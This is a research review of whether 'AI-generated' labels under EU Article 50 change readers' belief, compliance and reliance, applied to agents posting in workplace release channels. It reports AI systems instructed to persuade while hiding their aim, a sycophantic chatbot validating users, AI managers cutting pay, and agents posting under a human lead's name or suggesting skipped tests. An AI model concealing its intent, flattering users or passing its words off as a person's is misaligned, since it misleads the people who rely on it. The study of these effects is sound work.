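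Article 50 would probably have made little difference to the incident at Meta in March 2026. Meta said the employee already knew the advice came from a bot. Article 50(1) also does not require a notice to state whether anyone approved the answer.

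## Does an AI label change what readers believe?

The European Commission expects a notice under Article 50 to help people adjust their trust in an AI system. In recent experiments, however, people who read a persuasive message or talked with a persuasive chatbot generally changed their minds about as much with an identity label as without one. Some readers do judge labelled text to be less accurate, an effect that was clear in a large British study. None of these experiments took place in a workplace channel. Most participants were paid survey-takers who read about public policy or discussed their own beliefs, so they had less at stake than an engineer deciding whether to run a database migration.

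### A chatbot with and without a label

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the most direct test of an Article 50 notice. The researchers tested 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Each participant rated a policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers chose the 60 proposals because chatbots had persuaded people on them in an earlier study. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal. The survey introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

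The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups that differed only in the disclosure on the screen. Everyone talked to the same chatbot. Its server received no information about the groups, so the chatbot could not adapt its arguments to what people had seen.

| Group | What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No label (509 people) | A plain chat window | 12.6 points |
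| Identity label (494 people) | A card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot, then a banner above and below the chat | 13.1 points |
| Identity label plus intent disclosure (497 people) | The same card with the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions and its order to conceal its goal, then a banner about its aim of changing their opinion | 6.3 points |

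Participants had to stay on the card showing the identity label for at least ten seconds, and 97.8% of those who saw only this label correctly recalled it afterwards. Even so, the label made no practical difference to how far participants' views moved.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr supported that conclusion with an equivalence test, because a small or noisy study often finds no significant difference even when a real effect exists. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, then check whether their data rule out anything that large. Here the limit was 3.7 points in either direction. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes and the policy they discussed, the researchers estimated that the label changed persuasion by 0.06 points. The 90% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2.0 points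 less persuasion to 2.1 points more, entirely within the limit.

The limit of 3.7 points was fairly generous. A label that reduced persuasion by that much would have removed more than a quarter of the chatbot's effect, which a regulator might well think worthwhile. But the interval is narrower than the limit, so the label probably removed no more than about a sixth of the effect, and quite possibly none. The label also didn't meaningfully change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

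The most likely reason is that participants already knew they were talking with an AI. When the researchers asked whom they had talked with, 98% of the group without a label chose an AI chatbot, as did 99% of the other two groups. Almost 30% of the people who had seen no label even remembered seeing one. Participants could probably tell from the chatbot's polished, fact-filled replies.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their result does not show whether labels are useful in feeds, where people may not know who or what produced an item. In a workplace channel, an agent's reply to someone who tagged it is much like a chat, but an unprompted post is more like a feed item. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about unprompted posts.

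### Telling people what the chatbot was for

The intent disclosure cut persuasion roughly in half. It reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the identity label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw the disclosure reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads, and 15.5% used phrases such as "not convinced" in the chat, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. Those who saw the disclosure also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

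Participants who saw the intent disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organizations that used them. The identity label had neither effect.

The reduction does not seem to depend on a few unusual topics. The disclosure worked about as well on the half of the policies where people were harder to persuade as on the other half. The estimate was also negative for all 60 policies, but this is weaker evidence because the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar result from another experiment. People who received a strong warning that the model was politically biased were less likely to describe it as persuasive.

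An intent disclosure at work would probably produce a smaller reduction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosing the chatbot's aim, its method and its order to conceal the aim all together, so they cannot tell which part made people resist. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose would put most people on their guard much more than learning that the release manager wants launches to stay on schedule.

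It is also unclear whether a reduction would be good. The participants discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree, so the experiment cannot show whether those who resisted made better judgements. At work, if a label halved readers' belief in an agent's post, they would be more likely to rely on it too little when the agent is right.

Participants also saw the disclosure in only one conversation, so it could lose some of its effect at work as people get used to it. A disclosure's reliability depends on the company that writes it, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

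### Written messages and partners who seemed human

Almost everyone in the chatbot experiment recognized the AI without help, but readers of a short written message often cannot. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of labeling such messages in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In July 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The messages were about 100 words long and cited statistics and experts, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

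In the 2025 preprint *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, readers' support for the position in a message rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The increase was 9.4 points with an AI label, 10.7 with a human label and just under 9.4 with no label. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. All three groups also rated the message as about equally accurate and were about equally willing to share it.

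The label did change what people believed about the author. Without a label, 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% believed an AI had written it. So most of these readers learned something new from the label, but it didn't change their views of the policy.

This result may apply less to workplace labels because "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" is a flattering description, whereas Slack's suggested footer is a warning. There is also weak evidence that messages labeled as human-written persuade slightly more. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who disbelieved their label, the gap between the human and AI labels grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants' views moved 3.1 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

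Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether a chatbot's arguments work differently when people think it is human. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. The researchers introduced GPT-4o to some people as an AI and to others as an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the two introductions.

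The deception only partly worked. In the "expert" group, 45% showed in their comments about their partner that they thought it was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the others wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they excluded the people who had detected the AI.

A newer experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), contradicts this. Its final sample was 554 American and British adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. A chatbot argued with each of them against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a human. The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, so medical expertise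 cannot explain the larger drop. Participants did see the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

The size of that gap is uncertain because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those who remained may have been more trusting, which would exaggerate the effect of the human label. Ballot and colleagues compared the two groups on age, education, gender and initial belief, but did not measure how trusting they were. They suggest that the source matters more for health topics because they are personal, and that people may have become warier of AI since the earlier study. No one has tested either explanation directly.

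### When a label lowers judged accuracy

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that a label can affect readers. Its 3,861 participants were adults from a British panel that recruits people by drawing postal addresses at random. They represent the public much better than the volunteers in most label experiments, who sign up to online panels. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

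Readers rated the labelled article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. They were also slightly less interested in learning about the policy. Their support for the policy and their general concern about misinformation online did not change.

Half of the participants read a short explanation of generative AI before the article. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Their figures imply that the label lowered judged accuracy by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. In their mid-2024 survey, 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or were unsure, so part of the drop may reflect unfamiliarity. Engineers who work with agents every day would probably react less to the label, though nobody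 has repeated the study with such a group.

Earlier research on news headlines found a similar penalty. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, describe a 2022 experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which Americans rated human-written headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated. In Altay and Gilardi's own experiments, with 4,976 American and British participants, an AI label reduced ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.7 percentage points. Labeling headlines as false reduced them by 9.3 points. The AI label lowered ratings of both true and false headlines, so it did not help people tell them apart.

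Altay and Gilardi also tested what readers took the label to mean. The penalty disappeared when they told readers that AI had only improved the style of the text, or that it had written a first draft. It remained when they said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and when they gave no explanation. Without an explanation, readers seem to have assumed that no human had supervised the work.

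Labels do not always have this effect, even in news. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies and found no consistent penalty for AI authorship. Only ten of the studies examined disclosure, and most of those found no effect or one that depended on circumstances. Readers were more likely to be sceptical if the disclosure implied full automation without human oversight. In a 2024 experiment cited in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), Li and Yang put AI labels on both AI-generated misinformation and human writing. The labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy.

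A label can also make readers' judgements less accurate. In a Chinese experiment described in ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, Lin and Zhang showed people eight social media posts about science, half of them accurate. A red warning that software had detected AI-generated content made the accurate posts seem less credible and the false ones more credible. Health rumours on social media are very different from posts in a release channel, but the result is a reason not to assume that warier readers judge posts more accurately.

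### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because researchers measured different outcomes. Judged accuracy is how accurate a reader thinks a text is, while persuasion is a change in the reader's own view of the subject. A reader can rate an article as slightly less accurate because ChatGPT wrote it and still be persuaded by it. Wang and colleagues measured both outcomes in one sample and found that the label lowered judged accuracy but not support for the policy. Similarly, in *From AI labels to trust*, a label made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly reduce trust in them or the intention to share them.

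The distinction also applies to claims that AI labels make arguments less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments to be less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. That is an opinion about the arguments, and it doesn't show that the readers' own views changed less.

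This cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues measured support only once, after everyone had read a version of the article, so it is unclear whether the article persuaded anyone and therefore whether there was any effect for a label to weaken. More importantly, Gallegos and colleagues also had readers rate accuracy, and the average rating was 63.5 out of 100 with the AI label and 63.9 without one. Their data rule out a drop of 4 points, about the size of the drop the British study found on its own scale.

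Both teams collected their data in mid-2024, so changing attitudes to AI cannot explain the difference. The wording of the labels may explain it, because one named ChatGPT and the other described an "expert" model. Familiarity with AI may also explain it. About 39% of the American participants used conversational AI at least once a week, while a survey that Wang and colleagues cite put weekly use of ChatGPT in the UK at 7%.

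The difference between news and conversation probably matters too, mainly because readers assume different things about human checking. News readers expect a journalist to have checked the facts, so an AI label may suggest to them that nobody did. People in a conversation can also question a claim and judge the answer for themselves, but this seems less important, because the label did not hurt the messages about college athletes and other policies, which were one-way texts like news. A release channel is closer to news than to a chat in this respect, because an engineer who reads "safe to run" is likely to assume that someone tested the migration.

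The third possibility is that a label adds little when readers already know the information in it. This fits the chatbot experiment well, and it may also explain why a basic AI disclosure did no better than no label in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). It does not fit the result from Gallegos and colleagues, whose label gave most readers new information and still had no effect.

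A better explanation may be that a label changes belief when it tells readers something new that bears on whether the claim is true. A statistic about college sports revenue is equally good evidence whoever put it in the message, if readers accept the source it cites. A photograph is different, because if an AI made it, the event it shows may never have happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The intent disclosure also fits this explanation, because it gave people a reason to suspect that the chatbot had picked its facts to suit one side. This is an interpretation of separate studies, none of which varied the label's novelty and relevance together.

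### What this predicts for an agent's posts

Any prediction about a workplace channel is an inference from these experiments. An identity label will probably change belief very little when an agent posts from its own account. If the account's name, profile and style make it obvious that an AI is writing, the engineers already know that without a label. Their experience of whether the agent's past posts were right should matter more.

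One likely exception is a terse message from "Migration Check". Fixed scripts carry the same "APP" badge, so an engineer might take the message for the result of an automated test. The engineer would learn from a label that a language model had written the assurance, which bears directly on whether the migration is safe.

The prediction changes when an agent posts in the database lead's name, because colleagues are unlikely to tell from the style that the lead did not write the message. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked readers trained in machine learning to guess who had written summaries of research papers in their field. Only 3 of the 33 guesses about summaries written entirely by a language model were correct. The study had only 69 participants, but they resemble a software team more closely than the general public does.

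In this case a label would tell readers something new and relevant. "Tonight's database migration is safe to run" contains no statistic or citation for the engineer to weigh. The claim is persuasive mostly because the engineer assumes that a qualified person looked at the migration and is prepared to answer for it. An identity label would remove much of the reason for that assumption, so it should lower belief more here than it did in the experiments with well-sourced policy messages.

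Some evidence suggests that a human name adds credibility. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the quality of the same AI-written advice almost half a standard deviation higher with an expert's label than with no label. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated comments that contained reasoning errors. Among those who correctly identified their label, the average rating for logical accuracy was 3.35 with a human label, 2.48 with an AI label and 2.35 with none. The human label made bad arguments seem more logical, while the AI label made little difference. An agent that posts under the lead's name may gain the same advantage.

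A label's effect may also depend on whether readers believe a channel has both human and AI authors. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that used human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed the set contained both human and AI profiles. Colleagues who know people and agents share a channel are in a similar position.

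However, Boissin and colleagues found no advantage for a source presented as human, and even Ballot and colleagues studied conversations with strangers. An engineer knows the database lead and their record on migrations. That probably makes the lead's name more influential than the word "expert" was in an online survey, but no experiment shows by how much.

Believing the post less would help the engineer only if the agent's claim was less reliable than the lead's own word. If the lead had tested the migration and then let the agent announce the result, a label that said only "AI-generated" could make the result look unchecked, because many readers take those words to mean that no person was involved.

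## Does an AI label change whether people do what a message asks?

Agents also use channels to ask colleagues for things, as when "Migration Check" posts "Please approve tonight's database migration." Compliance means doing what such a message asks. A label could change compliance even if it doesn't change what people believe, because people agree to requests partly because of who is asking. For example, a manager may judge them for refusing, or a colleague may remember that they refused.

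In several experiments, people who thought they were dealing with an AI bought less, cooperated less or learned less from feedback. Some newer experiments found no such drop. None of these studies tested a request in a workplace channel. The closest was a month-long trial in a call centre, which put the label at the top of feedback emails.

### Sales calls and cooperation games in 2019

The most dramatic result comes from a study of telephone sales that is now seven years old. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) used data on more than 6,200 customers who were randomly assigned to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, says in its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, that the customers came from a financial services company. Some of those the chatbot called learned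 at the start that the caller was a bot, while others learned later or not at all.

When customers did not know they were talking to a bot, the bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. On those figures, a bot that identified itself at the start sold slightly less than an inexperienced worker. Customers who knew were curt, ended calls sooner, and judged the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

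The loss was smaller when the disclosure came late or the customer had experience with AI. An employer in the EU could not rely on late disclosure, because people must receive an Article 50 notice by their first interaction. Experience with AI is more relevant, since most software engineers now have plenty of it. A cold call is also an unusually weak request, because the customer owes the caller nothing and can hang up, whereas an engineer on duty has to deal with a request to approve a migration. The fall of four-fifths is therefore a poor guide to the release channel, and it is unverified whether the fall would be as large in sales today.

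In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either another person or a learning algorithm. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect, but each can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. The researchers told about half of the players the truth about whether their partner was a person or an algorithm and told the others the opposite, which separates the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's behaviour.

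The algorithm was slightly better than people at getting players to cooperate (46% of decisions, against 41%). But players cooperated less when they thought their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. Telling players that the algorithm was a bot lowered their cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel its advantage. The label had no significant effect in the first round, but it did in the next two, even among players whose partners had made the same moves, and the gap lasted through round 50. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this advice made essentially no difference.

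Players who cooperated more tended to earn more, so suspicion of the bot probably cost players money too, though this is only a correlation. Cooperation in a game is also only loosely related to complying with a request. Players defect to get more money or to avoid being exploited, and engineers rarely turn down requests for those reasons.

### What newer games add

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the older result depends on the setting, but they do not overturn it. In the laboratory study *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or another person. People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with a single exchange of messages before each game, and 85% with chat before every round. When they could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less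 with a human partner than with the AI, though the difference was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

This is good evidence that people can cooperate readily with something they know to be an AI. It is weaker evidence about labels, because the partners also behaved differently. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first. The experiment also had no group that played against people without chat, so it cannot show that talking removed a penalty.

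In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied 2,234 people in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group divided 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left out the third. Every player was human, and the experiment varied only whether opponents saw a player labelled as human or AI. In groups with both labels, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round.

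They joined slightly fewer deals (83.5% of rounds, against 88.2%), but most of the gap in earnings arose because they got less from the deals they joined. When players presented as human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers already differed, with 3.3 points for the "human" and 2.4 for the "AI". There was little sign that the gap in earnings shrank over the ten rounds as players got used to their partners.

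Slack's advice and the EU guidelines both call for agents to disclose whom they act for. Godazgar and colleagues tested whether people treat an agent better when they know it acts for a person. They described the AI players to some groups as independent agents and to others as delegates acting for a human. The "human" players' advantage was £0.160 per round with independent agents and £0.148 with delegates, a difference well within the range of chance. The equivalence test narrowly failed, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit from naming a human principal. The delegates in the game also acted for anonymous strangers, whereas an agent in the release channel would act for a colleague everyone knows.

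In a third kind of game, the label made almost no difference. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and one bot in each group and described the bot as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. With 236 participants, the data ruled out an effect of the label larger than five tokens. People responded mainly to how much the whole group had contributed.

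Players in that experiment saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had done. Mutzner and colleagues suggest this is why the label had so little effect. If they are right, the result does not apply well to a chat channel, where each request appears under a name. It may apply to a weekly summary that combines the work of several people and agents.

### Feedback emails in a call centre

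*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment closest to the case of workplace messages. It took place at a large Asian financial services company whose call-centre staff phoned borrowers about overdue payments. For a month, 265 recently hired employees received a daily email that quoted mistakes from the previous day's calls and recommended better wording. Either experienced managers or an AI system wrote the feedback.

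Each email opened by naming its source as either "a manager in the quality control department" or "the AI feedback system in the quality control department". The company chose the named source at random, independently of the real one, so half of the employees who received AI feedback were told it came from a manager, and half of those who received a manager's feedback were told it came from an AI. The managers did not know how the emails would describe them, so they could not adjust their effort to the named source.

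| Real source of the feedback | Source named in the email | Average daily payments collected (local currency) | Mistakes corrected by the fourth week |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 11,212 | 14.1 |
| AI | Manager | 11,882 | 18.4 |
| Manager | AI | 9,994 | 5.3 |
| Manager | Manager | 10,489 | 6.3 |

Employees whose feedback actually came from an AI collected 12.9% more than those whose feedback came from managers. The AI found more than twice as many mistakes per email and recommended more corrections for each. Employees who thought their feedback came from an AI collected 5.4% less than those who thought it came from a manager.

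The number of corrected mistakes is the better measure of compliance, because it counts faults from the first week's emails that no longer appeared in the fourth week's. Among people who received AI feedback, those who knew its source corrected about a quarter fewer mistakes than those who thought a manager had written it. The advice was equally good in both groups, so the label reduced compliance here. Even so, employees who knowingly received AI feedback collected about 7% more than those who knowingly received a manager's, so the company could disclose the AI and still benefit from using it.

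In a survey afterwards, employees who thought an AI had assessed them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI, though the difference in trust was much less clear. This suggests a label can reduce compliance for reasons unrelated to whether the message is right, but the survey cannot prove that worry caused the lower performance.

The drop also seemed to depend on time in the job, since it was clear among employees with up to about three months at the company and undetectable among those with four months or more. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest drop among the longer-serving staff. The participants were about 20 years old on average, still on probation and new to AI feedback, and none had been at the company longer than seven months. Engineers who have worked with agents for a year would probably react less.

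Tong and colleagues compared an AI's name with a manager's name, but did not test emails that named no source. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in their game. The penalty they found may therefore come partly from the extra weight people give to a human. So the call-centre result is most relevant to an agent that posts in the database lead's name, because a label there would replace an apparent human source with an AI.

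### Orders from an AI supervisor

Lower compliance can also be a benefit when an instruction is unethical. In four experiments with 1,701 participants in total, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023, *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors*) found that people consistently followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one, including when money was at stake. The first experiment suggested that the difference depended partly on perceived mind, or how far people think the supervisor has thoughts and intentions of its own. People's age and general tendency to comply without dissent also affected the result.

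People resist good advice from AI supervisors as well as bad orders, so a label that helps protect against bad orders may also make good advice less effective. In experiments reported in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (2024), participants were less likely to follow recommendations to behave ethically when an AI supervisor made them. The researchers attribute this to lower evaluation apprehension, or worry about what the other party will think of you. Someone who ignores a manager's reminder to declare a conflict of interest risks the manager's disapproval, and people seem to feel less of that pressure from software.

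People complied more when the AI supervisor seemed more human, so following Slack's advice to give agents functional names and non-human avatars might reduce compliance. A channel agent called "Sam" with a smiling face might get more people to follow its correct reminders, but partly because they had forgotten or never realized it was an AI.

Suggestions may meet less resistance than orders, so an agent that mentions in passing that a team could skip a test may be more dangerous than one that tells them to skip it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Behavioral AI Safety & Ethics* describes an experiment in which people could earn more by being dishonest. Advice generated by an algorithm increased unethical behaviour as much as advice written by humans.

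People may also accept treatment from an AI that they would resent from a manager. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), AI managers judged work more harshly than human managers and cut wages by 40%, yet workers stayed motivated. With AI managers, workers' sense of fairness depended less on whether the score matched their own view of their work. The experiment measured motivation, not whether workers obeyed orders. It is unverified whether anyone has repeated Lanz and colleagues' comparison with current AI agents.

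### When lower compliance is worth having

A label that reduces compliance with sound and faulty requests alike can still be worthwhile, depending on how common the faulty ones are and how much damage they do. Suppose an agent asks engineers to approve 200 changes, 10 of them faulty, and that the engineers would approve all 200 without a label. If a label lowers approvals by ten percentage points for both kinds, it stops one faulty change and holds up 19 sound ones.

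These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why the same label could be sensible for one agent and harmful for another. If a faulty migration could destroy customer data, preventing one may well justify 19 delays. If the agent only reminds people to update their tickets, a missed reminder is worse than a wrong one, so the label does more harm than good. A label on a more accurate agent also does less good relative to its harm, because fewer of the requests that people turn down are faulty. To avoid this problem, a label would have to reduce compliance mainly with faulty requests. The next section covers whether labels can do that.

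### An agent that asks for approval

If an agent posts from its own account, "Migration Check", to ask the engineer on duty to approve tonight's migration, an identity label should affect whether the engineer complies as little as it affects whether the engineer believes the post. People may well comply less with an agent than with a colleague, but the account name already has that effect because it shows that the request comes from an agent.

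The effect should be larger if the request appears in the database lead's name, because the engineer may find it awkward to refuse a senior colleague. A label would ease that pressure, so compliance should fall, though probably by much less than in the sales calls, since approving changes is part of the engineer's job. We can't estimate the size of the drop from the call-centre experiment, because it measured a month of work rather than a single decision like an approval.

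A label such as "AI agent, on behalf of [lead's name]" might restore some of that compliance. The bargaining experiment gives little reason to expect this when the principal is unnamed, but the lead is a colleague who will notice if the migration does not run. The engineer may therefore approve it to avoid the lead's disapproval rather than because it is safe.

An agent that answers questions may also get more approvals. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, a single conversation raised cooperation sharply. When people could chat before every round, about 40% of them played as if they would cooperate whatever the AI did, compared with 15% of those with human partners. The AI had rarely given them a reason to stop, so this doesn't prove that they would have kept cooperating if it had defected. An engineer who has approved 50 sound changes from the same agent is in a similar position, and approving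 whatever the agent proposes would defeat the purpose of asking for approval.

Approval differs from most of the behaviour in these experiments because the engineer is supposed to check the request before agreeing to it. A good label might lead more engineers to open the test results first without changing the approval rate. Measuring purchases, game moves and corrected mistakes can't detect that improvement. A company that tests labels in its own release channel should therefore record what engineers look at before they approve a change, as well as how often they approve.

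## Do labels stop people from relying on wrong answers?

An identity label is the same on every post an agent writes, so it is poorly suited to making readers reject mainly the wrong ones. Tests of general warnings, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", have had mixed and mostly disappointing results, and people heed a warning less when they see it every day. None of this research tested labels on agents' posts in a workplace channel. The closest study tested labels in a German hospital's email system that were about outside senders, not AI.

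A label can fail because readers don't notice it, because they already knew that an AI wrote the post, or because they learn something from it but still act as they would have without it. A brighter colour can help only readers who had overlooked the label.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on wrong AI answers. It distinguishes whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether it affects their decision. Nearly all the studies measured the decision, but few measured doubt or checking directly, so when a warning has no effect, it is often unclear why.

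### Counting right and wrong posts separately

Suppose an agent posts 100 recommendations in the release channel, 90 right and 10 wrong. Without a label, engineers act on 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Adding a label lowers both rates by ten percentage points.

| What the engineers do | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Act on a right post | 85.5 | 76.5 |
| Reject a right post (underreliance) | 4.5 | 13.5 |
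| Act on a wrong post (overreliance) | 8 | 7 |
| Reject a wrong post | 2 | 3 |

The label prevents one bad action but also prevents nine good ones. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that people would act on 80% of wrong answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time.

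Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage a bad action does and on what people do when they "reject" a post. If an engineer doubts a correct post, checks it and then goes ahead, the team loses some time but still takes the action.

A single accuracy score would hide most of this. The engineers make the right choice on 87.5 posts without the label and 79.5 with it, but they would score 90 by acting on every post without reading it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, similarly notes that people who follow a highly accurate system in everything may perform well but are merely complying with it. Researchers therefore need to count acceptance of right and wrong output separately.

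Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used a stricter version of this count. Participants answered a question alone, saw an AI's advice, and answered again. The researchers counted only cases where the first answer differed from the advice, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the advice had influenced the second answer. They divided the share of good advice that participants followed by the share of bad advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often, and a higher ratio means they follow good advice more often than bad.

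Even this ratio can mislead. Across all the posts in the invented case, it rises from 1.19 without the label to 1.21 with it, although the engineers have become no better at telling right from wrong. It rises because the same ten-point drop is a larger fraction of 80 than of 95. A higher ratio is convincing evidence only if people also keep following the good advice.

The ten-point drop in both rates is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because the agent's right and wrong posts all carry the same label. The label does distinguish the agent's posts from colleagues' posts, which would help if the agent made more mistakes than colleagues did. But it doesn't show whether tonight's claim about the migration is one of the agent's 90 right posts or one of its 10 wrong ones. The label could still reduce reliance on the wrong posts in particular if it led engineers to check posts, because checking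 would expose the wrong ones. Experiments can test whether it does.

### A warning that lowered trust but not influence

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (June 2026), by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, compares a plain identity label with stronger warnings. A sycophantic AI flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The experiment included 2,610 people who had experienced a personal conflict, such as a dispute about excluding someone. Each person discussed the conflict over eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable.

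Everyone talked to the same chatbot. One group saw no label, while the others saw different banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The table gives each banner's effect compared with no label, in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary.

| Banner | Opinion of the chatbot | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
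| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No detectable change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| A warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" | Less trusted and less objective (−0.11 to −0.18) | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same warning, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | Less trusted, less objective and lower in quality (−0.11 to −0.16) | −0.09 | −0.01 |

None of the effects in the last two columns was statistically significant. The plain label made no detectable difference to anything the researchers measured, probably because people chatting with a chatbot already know what it is. People who saw the explicit warnings trusted the chatbot slightly less and were less inclined to use it again, but they remained about as sure that they had behaved well and were no more willing to apologize or make amends.

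The result does not rule out a small benefit. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. The 95% confidence intervals for both explicit warnings included reductions of about 0.2 in people's belief that they were in the right. The evidence on willingness to repair the conflict is firmer for the longest warning, because its interval excluded any improvement above 0.09.

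Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. The warnings may have affected people's considered opinion of the chatbot but not how understood and validated they felt, and ratings of those feelings indeed barely changed. People may also have thought that flattery works on others but not on them. Or the warnings may have made them think they understood the system, which can increase reliance.

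This result is hard to apply to a release channel. Personal conflicts have no agreed right answer, and the chatbot took the user's side every time, so the experiment could not measure whether a warning also made people reject good advice. People also have a stronger personal interest in hearing that they were right in a quarrel than an engineer has in hearing that a migration is safe. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether labels are equally weak against factual errors.

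### Reminders that AI makes mistakes

Experiments on factual tasks partly answer this question. Of the methods that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study they describe, Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students working on diagnoses the standard warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but it did not change how the students used the advice. In another, Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

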